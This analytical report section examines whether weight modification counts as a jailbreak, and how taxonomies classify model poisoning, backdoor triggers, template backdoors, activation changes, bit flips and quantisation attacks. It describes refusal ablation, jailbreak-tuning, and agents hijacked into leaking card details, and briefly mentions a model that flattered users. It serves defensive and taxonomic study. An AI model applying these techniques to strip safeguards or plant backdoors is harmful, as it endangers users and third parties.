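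The broader categories group people who want a model without refusals with saboteurs who plant backdoors, or with companies that weakened a model by mistake. Defenders need to distinguish these cases because a saboteur's victim may want to inspect and repair the model, while a developer whose users are removing refusals has to act before releasing the weights or find a way to make the refusals harder to remove.

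## Whether weight modification is a kind of jailbreak

MITRE ATLAS and the survey by Hong and colleagues count the removal of a model's refusals as a jailbreak, while NIST uses the word only for attacks by prompt. Both usages are legitimate, but the choice affects how people read test results and which defences they look up. A developer who hears that a model "resists jailbreaks" may conclude that its safeguards would survive fine-tuning, even if nobody has tested that.

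### Two senses of the word

In the narrow sense, a jailbreak is an attack that uses prompts. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines jailbreaking as "generating and submitting prompts designed to bypass safeguards". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, included in *AI Act Documents*, asks developers for safety measures that withstand "fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking", which implies that the two are different. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic also keep to the narrow sense, and all 28 jailbreaks they tested transform the text that reaches the model.

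In the broad sense, a jailbreak is any way of defeating a model's safeguards. Arditi and colleagues write that open weights can be "jailbroken via fine-tuning". *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) calls fine-tuning "the most invasive form of white-box jailbreak". *PrisonBreak* (2024) uses "jailbreaking" for an attack that flips a few bits in the stored weights, and *Activation Surgery* (2026) uses it for interfering with activations.

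Some researchers do not clearly separate weight modification from jailbreaking. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "prompt-based jailbreaking", which implies that there are other kinds, but calls attacks through fine-tuning APIs "a distinct class". Its attack, jailbreak-tuning, combines a jailbreak prompt with a change to the weights.

### The two attacks side by side

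The table separates fine-tuning through an API from changes to a downloaded copy, because they differ in most of the properties that matter to a defender.

| Property | Prompt jailbreak of a hosted model | Fine-tuning through an API | Weight modification of a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Sending prompts | Submitting training examples | The weights |
| Cost before the first request | Nothing for a known prompt, a lot for a long automated search | A training job | A training run or an edit, or nothing if someone else has published an altered copy |
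| Extra cost per request | Longer prompts, and retries when they fail | Usually little or none | Usually none |
| Persistence | Until the provider blocks the method | Until the provider withdraws the altered model | Indefinite |
| Harmful requests answered | From a single request to nearly all | Nearly all, in the strongest attacks | Nearly all, in the strongest attacks |
| What the provider can see | Prompts and answers | Training examples, prompts and answers | Nothing |
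| Can a later fix reach the attacker? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss of ability | From almost none to severe | Often small, sometimes large | Often small, sometimes large |

Several of these differences depend on who runs the model. When someone runs a model on their own computer, the developer can see neither their jailbreak prompts nor their changes to the weights. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* describes the misuse of open-weight models as harder to prevent and trace, whatever method the attacker uses. A provider that hosts the model can at least inspect the text, although 19 of the 28 jailbreaks in the study by Zhu and colleagues used ciphers to disguise it.

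Changing the weights can take less computation than finding a good prompt. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues counted how many times each of their attacks ran the model. Their automated prompt searches took between 630 and 25,600 runs. Their fine-tuning attacks took between 1 and 16, each followed by a calculation of how to adjust the weights. A prompt that the researchers wrote by hand took none, but the count leaves out the time they spent writing it.

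Arditi and colleagues estimate that refusal ablation of a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5 in computing. Murphy and colleagues paid an average of about $50 for each fine-tuning job on a hosted model. These sums exclude the hardware needed to run a large model afterwards, which a user of a hosted chatbot doesn't have to buy.

An attacker can also spread the work of developing a prompt over many requests. Zhu and colleagues tested Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that searches for text to place before a question. One search produced 135 prefixes, and the researchers drew one at random for each question. The attacker still has to send a prefix every time, but the effort per request is much closer to that of using an altered model than to that of writing a jailbreak for a single request.

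Murphy and colleagues compared their fine-tuning attack with several strong prompt jailbreaks on a scale from 0 (useless to a criminal) to 1 (fully compliant, specific and convincing). The prompts scored below 0.6 on one Google model and below 0.5 on the others, while the strongest fine-tuning attacks scored 0.8 or more. The hosted models tested were those that customers could fine-tune in 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3 Haiku.

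Models' resistance to jailbreak prompts now varies greatly between providers. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every jailbreak in its tests, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were susceptible to numerous universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests.

The *Leaderboard* attributes the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. In May 2025, Anthropic deployed classifiers that screen conversations, and OpenAI deployed its own layers that July. Each improvement protected the hosted service as soon as the provider switched it on. Developers of open-weight models cannot do this because, as *TamperBench* points out, they cannot enforce a defence on copies that other people adapt and redistribute.

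### Whether prompts cost more ability

Until recently, researchers could argue that jailbreak prompts damaged a model's answers more than fine-tuning did. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this damage. Judging whether a harmful answer is correct is difficult and sometimes dangerous, so they made models refuse harmless questions in biology and mathematics, then used eight attacks to get past the refusals. They defined the jailbreak tax as

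tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the attack) / original accuracy

The accuracy after the attack includes only questions the model answered. If a model normally gets 80% of questions right and gets 60% right when jailbroken, the tax is 20/80, or 25%.

Attacks that were similarly successful at defeating refusal differed widely in their tax, the accuracy the model lost. Fine-tuning, one of the eight attacks, largely preserved accuracy, as did a prompt that showed the model many examples of compliance. An attack in which another model repeatedly rewrote the request reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. The tax was no lower for larger Llama models, up to 405 billion parameters, than for small ones.

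Newer evidence contradicts that last result. Zhu and colleagues applied their 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and took the best of ten ways of asking each question, as a determined attacker would. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, and Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. Under Boundary Point Jailbreaking, Opus 4.6 lost only about 2%. Stronger models lose less accuracy partly because they can decode complicated ciphers that defeat weaker ones.

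The tax remains, averaging 21.8% across all the models on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that required the least. In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%.

Fine-tuning can also reduce a model's abilities. Three of the four OpenAI models that Murphy and colleagues tested on exam questions scored about as well after jailbreak-tuning as before, but GPT-4.1 mini did worse, and Halloran later found an average loss of 13.4% in six open models. The studies used different tests, so their percentages are not comparable. Even so, loss of ability no longer distinguishes prompts from changes to the weights, because either can leave a model's abilities nearly intact or ruin them.

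### The case for one class

The argument for counting weight modification as a jailbreak is that it has the same goal as a prompt-based jailbreak, exploits the same failure of training and causes the same harm.

Weight modification most clearly resembles jailbreaking in its goal. Attackers use both to get help that the developer trained the model to withhold, which is why NIST classifies both under misuse enablement. But the goals only partly overlap. An attacker may jailbreak a company's AI agent to use its tools or reach its data, which an altered model on the attacker's own computer can't provide. Some people also remove a model's refusals before they have any particular request in mind.

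A person who loses money to a fraudulent email suffers the same harm whether the fraudster used a prompt or altered the model's weights. The total harm can still differ. An altered copy works for everyone who downloads it, including people who could not have written a jailbreak. On the other hand, the most capable models are hosted, and a successful prompt against one of them may give more dangerous help than an altered open model. *TamperBench* puts open models several months behind the most capable hosted ones, which limits this difference but does not remove it.

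Success rates can't show which attack is more harmful. *Activation Surgery* notes that many studies count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if the answer is vague or incomplete.

The more ambitious claim, about training, is that refusal is a thin layer over abilities that remain intact. If so, every jailbreak may be a way around that layer. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) makes the claim more precise, stating that some adversarial suffixes have the same effect inside the model as refusal ablation. It uses this idea for defence, treating an unusually weak refusal signal as a sign that a prompt may be a jailbreak. However, its evidence for the equivalence comes from Arditi and colleagues, who studied only one suffix in one model.

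Other prompts work differently. *HARC* (2026) separated the signal that a request is harmful from the signal to refuse it, then measured both under three jailbreaks:

- A role-play prompt left the harm signal active but suppressed refusal.
- A prompt that another model had rewritten suppressed the harm signal, although the refusal signal was active.
- A request in the form of a programming task suppressed both.

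Attacks on the weights also differ in mechanism. The attack in *PrisonBreak* does not control the refusal direction and leaves more of the refusal signal in place than ablation does. If attacks had to share a mechanism to form a class, neither prompt jailbreaks nor weight modifications would clearly qualify.

Some jailbreaks exploit a failure of the filter around a model rather than a failure of the model's training. Zhu and colleagues ran Boundary Point Jailbreaking against Anthropic's classifiers, which sit outside the model. On three protected Claude models, between 92% and 100% of the disguised requests got past the classifiers. The researchers suspect that the prefix added to each request misleads the classifier while the model ignores it.

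### Predicting prompt attacks from tampering

If weight modification and jailbreaking exploit related weaknesses, a model's resistance to one should help predict its resistance to the other. Che and colleagues tested this on a large scale.

Che and colleagues contrast model tampering, which alters a model's weights or activations, with attacks on its input. Testing with prompts gives only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave, because testers may not find the prompts that produce its worst behaviour. Che and colleagues borrow an idea from engineering, where designers make buildings withstand several times the load they expect. Tampering puts a model under more stress than a user could with prompts alone, so it might reveal weaknesses that testers have not yet found prompts for.

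For most of the experiment, the researchers used eight unlearning methods to suppress Llama 3 8B's knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved eight versions from each method and added one published by other researchers, for 65 models in all. They tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks. Two of the tampering attacks changed activations, and four changed weights by pruning or by further training on harmless or hazardous text.

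A multiple-choice test measured how much knowledge came back. The original model scored 70%, and guessing would give 25%. The table shows four of the eight methods.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of language memory (ELM) | 24% | 38% | 71% |
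| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting looks almost perfect when tested only with prompts, but tampering restored nearly all the missing knowledge. TAR resisted tampering best, but this result is unhelpful because the model could barely hold a conversation.

Che and colleagues report that 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo the best unlearning methods. An appendix also lists runs of 25 and 50 steps, but the conclusion does not depend on them. A single step raised scores by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

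For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt attack that it had kept secret from the researchers defending the models, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. A developer could therefore use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might achieve, even if customers will never be able to fine-tune the model.

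The estimate can be far too cautious, as it was for representation rerouting. It is most informative when fine-tuning fails, but in this study fine-tuning rarely failed on a model that still worked well.

Milder tampering was better at showing which models were more vulnerable. Pruning, fine-tuning on harmless text and changes to activations tended to recover more knowledge from the models that were also weaker against prompts. Che and colleagues used the results of some attacks to predict the worst result from a prompt. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between prediction and outcome rose modestly, from 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks to 0.83 when the set could include tampering.

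Three underlying patterns also accounted for 89% of the variation in how well all 11 attacks worked across the models. Che and colleagues take this as a sign that the attacks exploit related mechanisms. But while the prompt attacks were strongly correlated with one another (0.78 to 0.97), the tampering attacks were generally less correlated with prompt attacks and with one another.

The study supports a link between tampering and prompt attacks, but mainly for suppressed knowledge. It tested refusal on only nine models, too few to show a reliable correlation between tampering and the five prompt attacks, although fine-tuning again tended to be stronger. Tampering results correlated well with those of a separate multi-turn prompt attack. All the models in both experiments were derived from Llama 3 8B. On a different biology test, tampering success was a poor predictor of prompt attack success.

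### Jailbreak-tuning

Murphy and colleagues examined the link in the other direction, asking whether a jailbreak prompt that works well on an unmodified model also makes fine-tuning more effective. In jailbreak-tuning, the attacker includes a jailbreak prompt in the training examples and uses it again on the fine-tuned model. The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as well as two open-weight models.

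The researchers compared each jailbreak's score as a prompt alone with its score in jailbreak-tuning. The two scores rose together, even when prompts that had scored zero on their own were left out. Adding a jailbreak prompt to a model after ordinary harmful fine-tuning gave only part of the effect, so the training and the prompt reinforced each other.

Murphy and colleagues caution that they had relatively few data points, especially for prompts that worked well alone. They do not fully know why the combination is so effective. One possible explanation is that both attacks exploit the same weakness. Another is that a prompt which already makes refusal less likely leaves less for the training to change, which would produce the same correlation even if the two attacks acted on different parts of the model.

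Some of their results don't fit well with the idea of a single shared weakness. Innocuous additions to the training examples also made fine-tuning more harmful in several hosted models, even though these additions have no effect as jailbreaks on their own. If the strength of a fine-tuning attack came only from the strength of the prompt inside it, the additions should have made no difference.

Even so, the correlation could help defenders. Testing prompts takes fewer resources than fine-tuning a model for every possible attack, so a provider could use prompt tests to decide which fine-tuning attacks to guard against first. But the provider could not infer that a model that resists prompt jailbreaks will also resist fine-tuning. Murphy and colleagues stress that a complete solution to prompt jailbreaks would still leave fine-tunable models exposed.

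### The case for two classes

The argument for the narrow sense is that the two attacks need different access and call for different defences.

Access to the weights does not cleanly separate weight modification from jailbreak prompts, because some of the strongest methods for finding those prompts use the weights to calculate which changes to the text would help. *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) therefore lists these methods as white-box attacks, in the same group as adversarial fine-tuning.

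The distinction between jailbreaks and weight modification is easier to defend if it is based on the access an attacker needs to carry out the attack, rather than to prepare it. An attacker needs only query access to use a finished prompt, however they found it, while changing a model always requires some control over its parameters.

The argument from defences is stronger. Representation rerouting blocked the five prompt attacks almost completely but failed against fine-tuning, so a defence can work well against one kind of attack and hardly at all against the other. Che and colleagues also note that Meta reported no tampering tests before releasing Llama 2 and Llama 3. Meta could not have learned from prompt tests how easily people would remove the refusals from the released models.

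There are still two objections to treating weight modification and jailbreaking as separate kinds of attack. Some defences help against both, most obviously leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model. Many defences also depend more on who runs the model than on whether its weights have changed.

| | The provider runs the model | The attacker runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt jailbreak** | Refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans | Refusal training |
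| **Weight modification** | Checks on training examples, tests of the altered model, filters, monitoring and account bans | Resistance to tampering, if the developer has built it in |

Classifying attacks by whether they use prompts or change weights would separate the rows of this table but not the columns. Filters appear only in the left column, in both rows. The EU code partly accounts for this difference between columns, because developers following it are expected to consider how they release and distribute a model when choosing safety measures.

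### Counting harms and choosing defences

The broad sense of "jailbreak", which includes weight modification, is more useful for counting harms. Suppose a government wants to know how many frauds involved a language model that should have refused to help. A count limited to prompts would miss frauds committed with altered models. It might fall simply because criminals had switched methods, even though the victims, the losses and the failure of the safeguard were the same. The broad sense also suits a developer estimating how much damage a model could do once its refusals fail, since that depends more on the model's abilities than on how someone bypassed the refusals.

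Someone choosing defences needs the narrow sense of "jailbreak" and a note of who runs the model. In the broad sense, an attack recorded only as a "jailbreak" could be a prompt sent to a hosted chatbot, a job submitted to a fine-tuning API or a change to a downloaded copy, and each needs a different response.

Test results are another reason to use "jailbreak" in the narrow sense. Claude Fable 5 resisted every jailbreak in the *AI Security Leaderboard*, which is good evidence about prompts sent to a hosted model with its filters in place. For an open-weight model, a perfect score on the same prompts would not show whether it resists misuse after its weights are changed, which matters more because anyone who downloads the model can change them. When *TamperBench* let attackers change the weights or activations, all 21 models in its main comparison became much more likely to give harmful help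 while keeping at least 90% of their score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

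## Model poisoning and other bordering cases

An attacker can poison a model or remove its safeguards with the same edit to the same weights. Vassilev and colleagues classify both under model control, and MITRE's definition of Poison AI Model is broad enough to cover either. To tell them apart, an analyst has to ask whose model the attacker changed, whom the change deceives and whom it harms.

### Three questions about the people involved

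It is more useful to ask who will rely on a modified model than whose model the attacker changed. A saboteur who plants a hidden fault often works on a private copy, just like a fraudster who wants a model without refusals. The poisoning that Vassilev and colleagues describe does its damage later, when the saboteur offers the model to developers who build on other people's work.

Deception better separates poisoning from safeguard removal. A fraudster who removes a model's safeguards knows that it no longer refuses, and so does anyone who downloads it for that reason, whereas the victim of poisoning believes the model is sound. Fine-tuning APIs complicate this distinction because a customer may deceive the provider about the purpose of the training examples. This is still safeguard removal, because the customer who uses the altered model knows what it will do. The provider does not rely on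 that model, and other customers keep using the original.

The two attacks also usually harm different people. A model without refusals mainly endangers people other than its users, while a poisoned model mainly endangers its users. Poisoned coding assistants that suggest insecure code, which Vassilev and colleagues mention, can be an exception, because insecure code often harms the customers of the company that shipped it.

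### One file under two names

Suppose a hobbyist removes the refusals from an open-weight model and publishes the result as "uncensored", with a description of the change, so the label misleads nobody. In NIST's terms, the hobbyist has used model control for misuse enablement. If the hobbyist removed the refusals by further training, the attack is fine-tuning circumvention. In ATLAS, the change is an LLM Jailbreak, and a criminal who downloads the model to write phishing emails has obtained a tool, which ATLAS classifies under Generative AI.

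Someone else then copies the file and uploads it again under the original model's name. A company downloads it for a customer service chatbot, believing it still has the developer's refusal training. The weights in the two uploads are identical, but the company is the victim of a supply chain attack. In ATLAS, the file now fits Poison AI Model, and the second upload fits Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts.

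NIST's vocabulary fits this case less well. The glossary associates poisoning with interference during a model's training, which is what the hobbyist did openly. The impostor deceived the company but didn't change any parameters. "Model poisoning" would describe the attack well if one person had done both, but since two people were involved, the broader category of supply chain attacks (NISTAML.05) is more accurate. For that category, Vassilev and colleagues recommend recording where models and other components come from.

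The passed-off file is a crude form of sabotage because the company could discover the problem by sending the chatbot a few harmful requests before launch. A typical backdoor would not show up in such a test.

A model that is honestly labelled as uncensored can still be poisoned. If the hobbyist had also planted a backdoor, people who wanted an uncensored model would have received a second change they did not want, and even a criminal among them would be a victim of poisoning. An unintended side effect, by contrast, is a defect and not an attack. Fafuła found that ablated models predicted rising share prices more often than the originals did, but there is no sign that their maker planned this.

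### A backdoor that works as a universal jailbreak

In one kind of backdoor that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the trigger is a word or phrase that acts as a universal jailbreak. The model refuses harmful requests as usual until someone adds the phrase, and then it complies with whatever they ask. Write θ for the original weights, θₚ for the poisoned weights, x for a harmful request and t for the trigger:

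f(x; θₚ) = refusal

f(x + t; θ) = refusal

f(x + t; θₚ) = harmful help

The attack needs both poisoned weights and a prompt containing the trigger phrase, because neither has a visible effect without the other. The two may come from different people at different times.

NIST's taxonomy puts planting a backdoor through RLHF and sending the phrase that triggers it in different classes. Planting the backdoor is backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023). The attacker may need only control over training data, because developers often collect RLHF feedback from many people, some of whom could be hostile. Sending the phrase is a jailbreak in NIST's narrow sense and needs only query access.

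In MITRE ATLAS, planting a backdoor falls under Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020), which includes backdoors "activated by specific inputs", or under Poison AI Model if the attacker edited the weights directly. Using the trigger phrase falls under Insert Backdoor Trigger (AML.T0043.004), but MITRE labels that technique for predictive AI only. LLM Jailbreak is a better match for a chatbot.

Classifying this attack by who is deceived and who is harmed gives a mixed result. It deceives the developer, who believes that refusal training has worked, and this is typical of poisoning. The harm falls mainly on outsiders, as it does when someone removes the refusals from a private copy. A record of the attack needs both labels because a defender who saw only "jailbreak" might block the trigger phrase and leave the poisoned weights in service, while one who saw only "poisoning" might overlook filters.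 Filters can still catch the harmful request because it appears in plain words beside the trigger.

Ordinary safety tests can easily miss such a backdoor, because the model refuses when the trigger is absent. Searching for an odd word may not be enough either, because researchers have also used long passages, topics and cues in other languages as triggers, according to Li and colleagues. Further training does not reliably remove backdoors. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which backdoors survived both users' fine-tuning and additional safety training.

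Li and colleagues tested a backdoor meant to transfer from one language to another. Earlier work had reported almost perfect transfer in larger models, but transfer failed completely in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

### Refusals lost by accident

In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning could erode a chat model's refusals even when the training data looked harmless. *Amnesia* (Raza, Matyunin and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as covering both modest amounts of harmful data and benign-looking data with labels chosen by an adversary. Li and colleagues (2026) and Cao and colleagues (2026) found the same effect with entirely harmless data.

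If a law firm fine-tunes a model on contracts and the resulting chatbot is more compliant, the firm has not suffered an attack in NIST's sense, because Vassilev and colleagues exclude design and implementation flaws that cause failures "outside the context of adversarial use". If a user then asks the chatbot for help with a fraud and gets it, that may not count as a jailbreak either, because the user did nothing to get around a restriction. Someone could therefore lose money to the fraud without any step counting as an attack.

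The result under ATLAS is similar. MITRE describes both LLM Jailbreak and Poison AI Model as things adversaries do, so the accident is neither. MITRE instead warns about it in the entry on model alignment, which is a mitigation.

The classification of this case depends on intent, which a provider can't see in the training data. Now that the effect is public knowledge, an attacker could upload a harmless data set in the hope of weakening a model's refusals. The law firm's upload might look the same, but only the attacker's would count as an attack, namely fine-tuning circumvention. The distinction doesn't affect testing, since the provider needs to check in both cases whether the altered model still refuses, but it matters later when the provider decides whether to close the account.

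### Changes that last for a single run

Raza and colleagues made open-weight models produce harmful content by changing the models' activations at runtime. They did no training and did not change the weights or prompts. The attack requires full access to the model's internals, which an ordinary customer of a hosted service lacks.

NIST's taxonomy has no name for an attack that rewrites activations, though the attack's goal falls under misuse enablement. An attacker who can rewrite activations on their own machine could usually rewrite the parameters too, so they have model control, but this attack does not use it.

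The attack counts as an LLM Jailbreak in ATLAS if it is classified by its result. MITRE lists prompts, changes to the weights and changes to "safety mechanisms" as ways to achieve a jailbreak. Interference with activations fits only the last, and only if trained-in refusal counts as a safety mechanism.

This attack differs from weight modification because it leaves the weights file on disk identical to the developer's, and its effect ends when the altered program stops. But the model can behave just as it would after refusal ablation of its weights, and the output puts the same people at risk. The attacker's goal is a better basis for classification than where the change is made or how long it lasts, so this attack is a form of safeguard removal.

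The classification changes if someone builds the interference into a model that other people use. The effect then returns every time those users start the model, and they become the victims. MITRE's technique Modify AI Model Architecture (AML.T0018.001) covers extra processing steps and even a separate network that an adversary inserts to change the model's behaviour for certain inputs. Comparing the model's original weights with the developer's would not necessarily reveal either change.

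### A changed template around unchanged weights

People who run open-weight models often download a single file that contains more than the weights. It may include a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the sequence of tokens the model expects and marks which parts come from the system prompt, the user and the model. If m is the conversation and T the template, the model's answer is

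f(T(m); θ)

A prompt jailbreak changes m, weight modification changes θ, and a template attack changes T.

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested altered templates on 18 models from seven families. Each template worked normally until the user's message contained a certain phrase, then placed a hidden instruction ahead of the operator's system prompt. The researchers chose phrases that users might well type anyway, so the attacker did not have to be present.

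When the trigger appeared, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. The wrong answers sounded plausible. For example, one model wrote that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest. The trigger alone, or the altered template alone, changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. Another hidden instruction made models include a web address chosen by the attacker in about 90% of answers when the trigger appeared, and in none without it. Results were similar in four programs for running models.

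The effects were more serious in agents, which can act as well as write. In all four trials with the trigger, a shopping agent sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally. On one benchmark of agent hijacking, two models carried out the attacker's task in 61% and 69% of cases, and a third did so in 19%. Fogel and colleagues attribute the third model's lower rate to its long reasoning, which often stayed on the user's task or ran out of space, and do not regard it as a safety property.

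Defences aimed at prompts did little against the hidden instruction. One cut an attack's success rate from 83% to 36%, but left the agent unable to complete any legitimate tasks. The altered files also passed all the automated security scans on Hugging Face.

None of these tests involved removing refusals. But Fogel and colleagues cite an earlier study, *ChatBug*, in which input that did not follow the training format led models to comply with requests they would otherwise have refused. A faulty template could therefore weaken a model's refusals, even if the person who packaged the file introduced the fault by mistake.

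On 31 July 2026, MITRE added a technique to ATLAS that precisely matches the attack, Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003). It covers altered templates and similar components. MITRE notes that these can manipulate output "without changing model weights" and rates the technique "Demonstrated". On the same day, MITRE revised the parent technique, Manipulate AI Model, to cover a model's "bundled components", so it now applies to everything in the package that people download, including the weights.

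NIST's taxonomy has no entry for this attack, which fits best as an unnamed kind of supply chain attack. It is not model poisoning, because the parameters do not change. It resembles prompt injection in that hidden text reaches the model as an instruction. But Vassilev and colleagues define prompt injection as exploiting the combination of untrusted input with a prompt from a more trusted party, and here the attacker has altered the trusted part. Classified by the attacker's goal, the false answers are an integrity violation and the theft of card details is a privacy compromise. Source code control would have been a closer match, but NIST dropped it from its list of attacker capabilities for generative AI about a year before the template study appeared.

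The location of the change matters a great deal to a defender in this case, because a template is readable text. Pillar Security, the company behind part of the research, points out in *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* that anyone who reads a template can identify added logic, which is not true of weights. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates among about 180,000 repositories of GGUF files, the most common format for such packages, so a platform could plausibly review each template.

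Templates can also contain safeguards. Pillar Security reports that a hardened template, combined with a safety-focused system prompt, raised jailbreak refusal rates by an average of 12.5% across seven models. Anyone who runs the model privately can replace that template, which removes a safeguard without altering the weights.

Malware hidden in weights changes their values but not how the model behaves. MITRE files malicious code in model files under Embed Malware (AML.T0018.002). A definition of poisoning based only on whether the weights have changed would include this malware and exclude the template backdoor, which changes the model's behavior without changing its weights.

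### Flipped bits in memory

While a model is running, its weights are stored in the computer's memory as bits. Vassilev and colleagues mention Rowhammer, a software attack that causes errors in memory chips, as a way to extract information about a model. The attacker has to run a program on the same machine as the victim's model, but the program needs no special privileges. The 2024 study *PrisonBreak*, by contrast, showed that flipping a few bits in the weights was enough to jailbreak a model. Such a small change can matter because, in a common 16-bit format, flipping one bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into 32,768.

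Under NIST's taxonomy, the bit-flip attack is best described as misuse enablement through model control, although the attacker has far less control over the parameters than someone with released weights or access to a fine-tuning API. It is not model poisoning, because the bits flip in a model that is already in use, and it is not fine-tuning circumvention, because it involves no training.

Two ATLAS entries, LLM Jailbreak and Poison AI Model, fit this case. Both mention direct changes to the weights, and neither requires the change to happen during training. LLM Jailbreak is the better choice if the attacker wants the model's help with something harmful. Its tactics suit this case because the model has an operator whose safeguards the attacker is trying to evade. Poison AI Model fits better if the aim is to make the model fail for its other users.

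The flipped bits exist only in memory, so reloading the weights from an intact file restores the original model. Until then, everyone who uses that running copy may get altered answers. A prompt jailbreak is also temporary, but it normally affects only one conversation. Someone who has their own copy of the weights has no reason to attack the memory, since editing the file is easier.

### Behaviour that appears after quantisation

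Quantisation means storing a model's weights at lower precision so that it needs less memory and computing power. Vassilev and colleagues give the usual change as one from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit or 4-bit ones. In a simplified version, each weight w moves to the nearest multiple of a step s:

w′ = s × round(w / s)

Quantisation with a step of 0.1 rounds weights of 0.26 and 0.34 to 0.3. The quantised model normally behaves much like the original, but its weights differ from those the developer tested.

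An attacker can exploit this difference. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which widely used quantisation methods produced a harmful model from a full-precision version that appeared benign. The attacker needs control of the full-precision weights and a way to get other people to use them, but no access to the victim's computer, because the victim brings out the harmful behaviour by quantising the model. Li and colleagues describe a similar attack in which the attacker publishes an adapter with a backdoor and users merge it into their own models.

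This attack is model poisoning under NIST (NISTAML.051), because the attacker offers other people a maliciously designed model, but Vassilev and colleagues discuss it separately in a passage on quantised models that has no identifier. In ATLAS it fits Poison AI Model. The July revision of the parent technique also mentions malicious behaviour that appears only under certain "deployment conditions", and low precision is such a condition. The storage format acts as the trigger, so no one has to type a trigger phrase.

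How this case is classified depends on who the victim is. A person who wants a model without refusals for private use has no reason to hide the change until after quantisation. Hiding it makes sense only if someone else will inspect the full-precision version first.

Such an inspection can give false reassurance. Fogel and colleagues note that the original developers usually release full-precision weights and that other people make most of the quantised files. The person who tests a model and the person who deploys it may therefore be working with different weights.

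Quantisation can also weaken a model without an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues warn that errors from lower precision make models less robust to attacks, and that researchers have studied this less in generative than in predictive AI. They advise organisations to keep monitoring quantised models. If a model behaves worse after quantisation, the cause could be model poisoning or a flaw that NIST's taxonomy leaves out of scope.

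### Where the axes conflict

The table gives the best available labels and the axis that does most to decide each case.

| Case | What changes, and for how long | NIST | ATLAS | Deciding axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly labelled "uncensored" model | Weights, for as long as people keep the file | Misuse enablement | LLM Jailbreak, then Generative AI if a criminal obtains it | Victim |
| The same file under the original's name | Only the name | Supply chain attack | Poison AI Model, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts | Victim |
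| Backdoor that acts as a universal jailbreak | Weights lastingly, the prompt each time | Backdoor poisoning, then jailbreak | Training Data Poisoning or Poison AI Model, then LLM Jailbreak | Location |
| Harmless fine-tuning | Weights, until someone retrains or replaces the model | Out of scope | A caution under model alignment | Intent |
| Changed activations | Activations, during a run | Misuse enablement, no named attack | LLM Jailbreak | Intent |
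| Altered template | Template, until someone replaces it | Supply chain attack, no named attack | Modify Prompt Construction Logic | Location |
| Flipped bits | Weights in memory, until the model reloads | Misuse enablement, no named attack | LLM Jailbreak or Poison AI Model | Intent |
| Harm after quantisation | Weights, from quantisation onwards | Model poisoning | Poison AI Model | Victim |

Whether an attack persists does not determine how any of these cases is classified, although it matters for recovery. Persistence also cannot be inferred from where the attack makes its change. Flipped bits change the weights but disappear when the model reloads, while an altered template persists across reloads without changing the weights.

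The template attack is the clearest case in which classifying by location and classifying by victim give different results. A company with a backdoored template is in much the same position as one with backdoored weights, since both trusted a malicious download. Classifying by victim would therefore group the two attacks together, and MITRE does list them side by side under Manipulate AI Model. NIST separates them because its definition of model poisoning depends on control of the parameters. That separation is useful for repairs, because the company can fix a bad template by replacing a short piece of text but would have to replace or retrain bad weights.

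Classifying accidental fine-tuning by intent gives a different result from classifying it by location. An investigator who wants to know whether someone committed an attack has to establish intent, which can't be determined from the weights. A company whose chatbot has stopped refusing harmful requests can start by locating the fault, before it knows whether anyone meant harm. If reloading the model restores its refusals, the fault was probably in memory. If not, the company still has to check the template, the software that runs the model and the weights themselves.

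## Defending models whose weights others hold

A company can respond to a fault in its own chatbot by reloading the weights, replacing a template or taking the service offline, but a developer that has published a model's weights can do none of this for copies other people hold. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the developer also cannot enforce filters, monitor users or close their accounts.

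Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

The developer can control whether and how to release the model, what knowledge it contains, and how hard its refusals are to remove, but only before publication.

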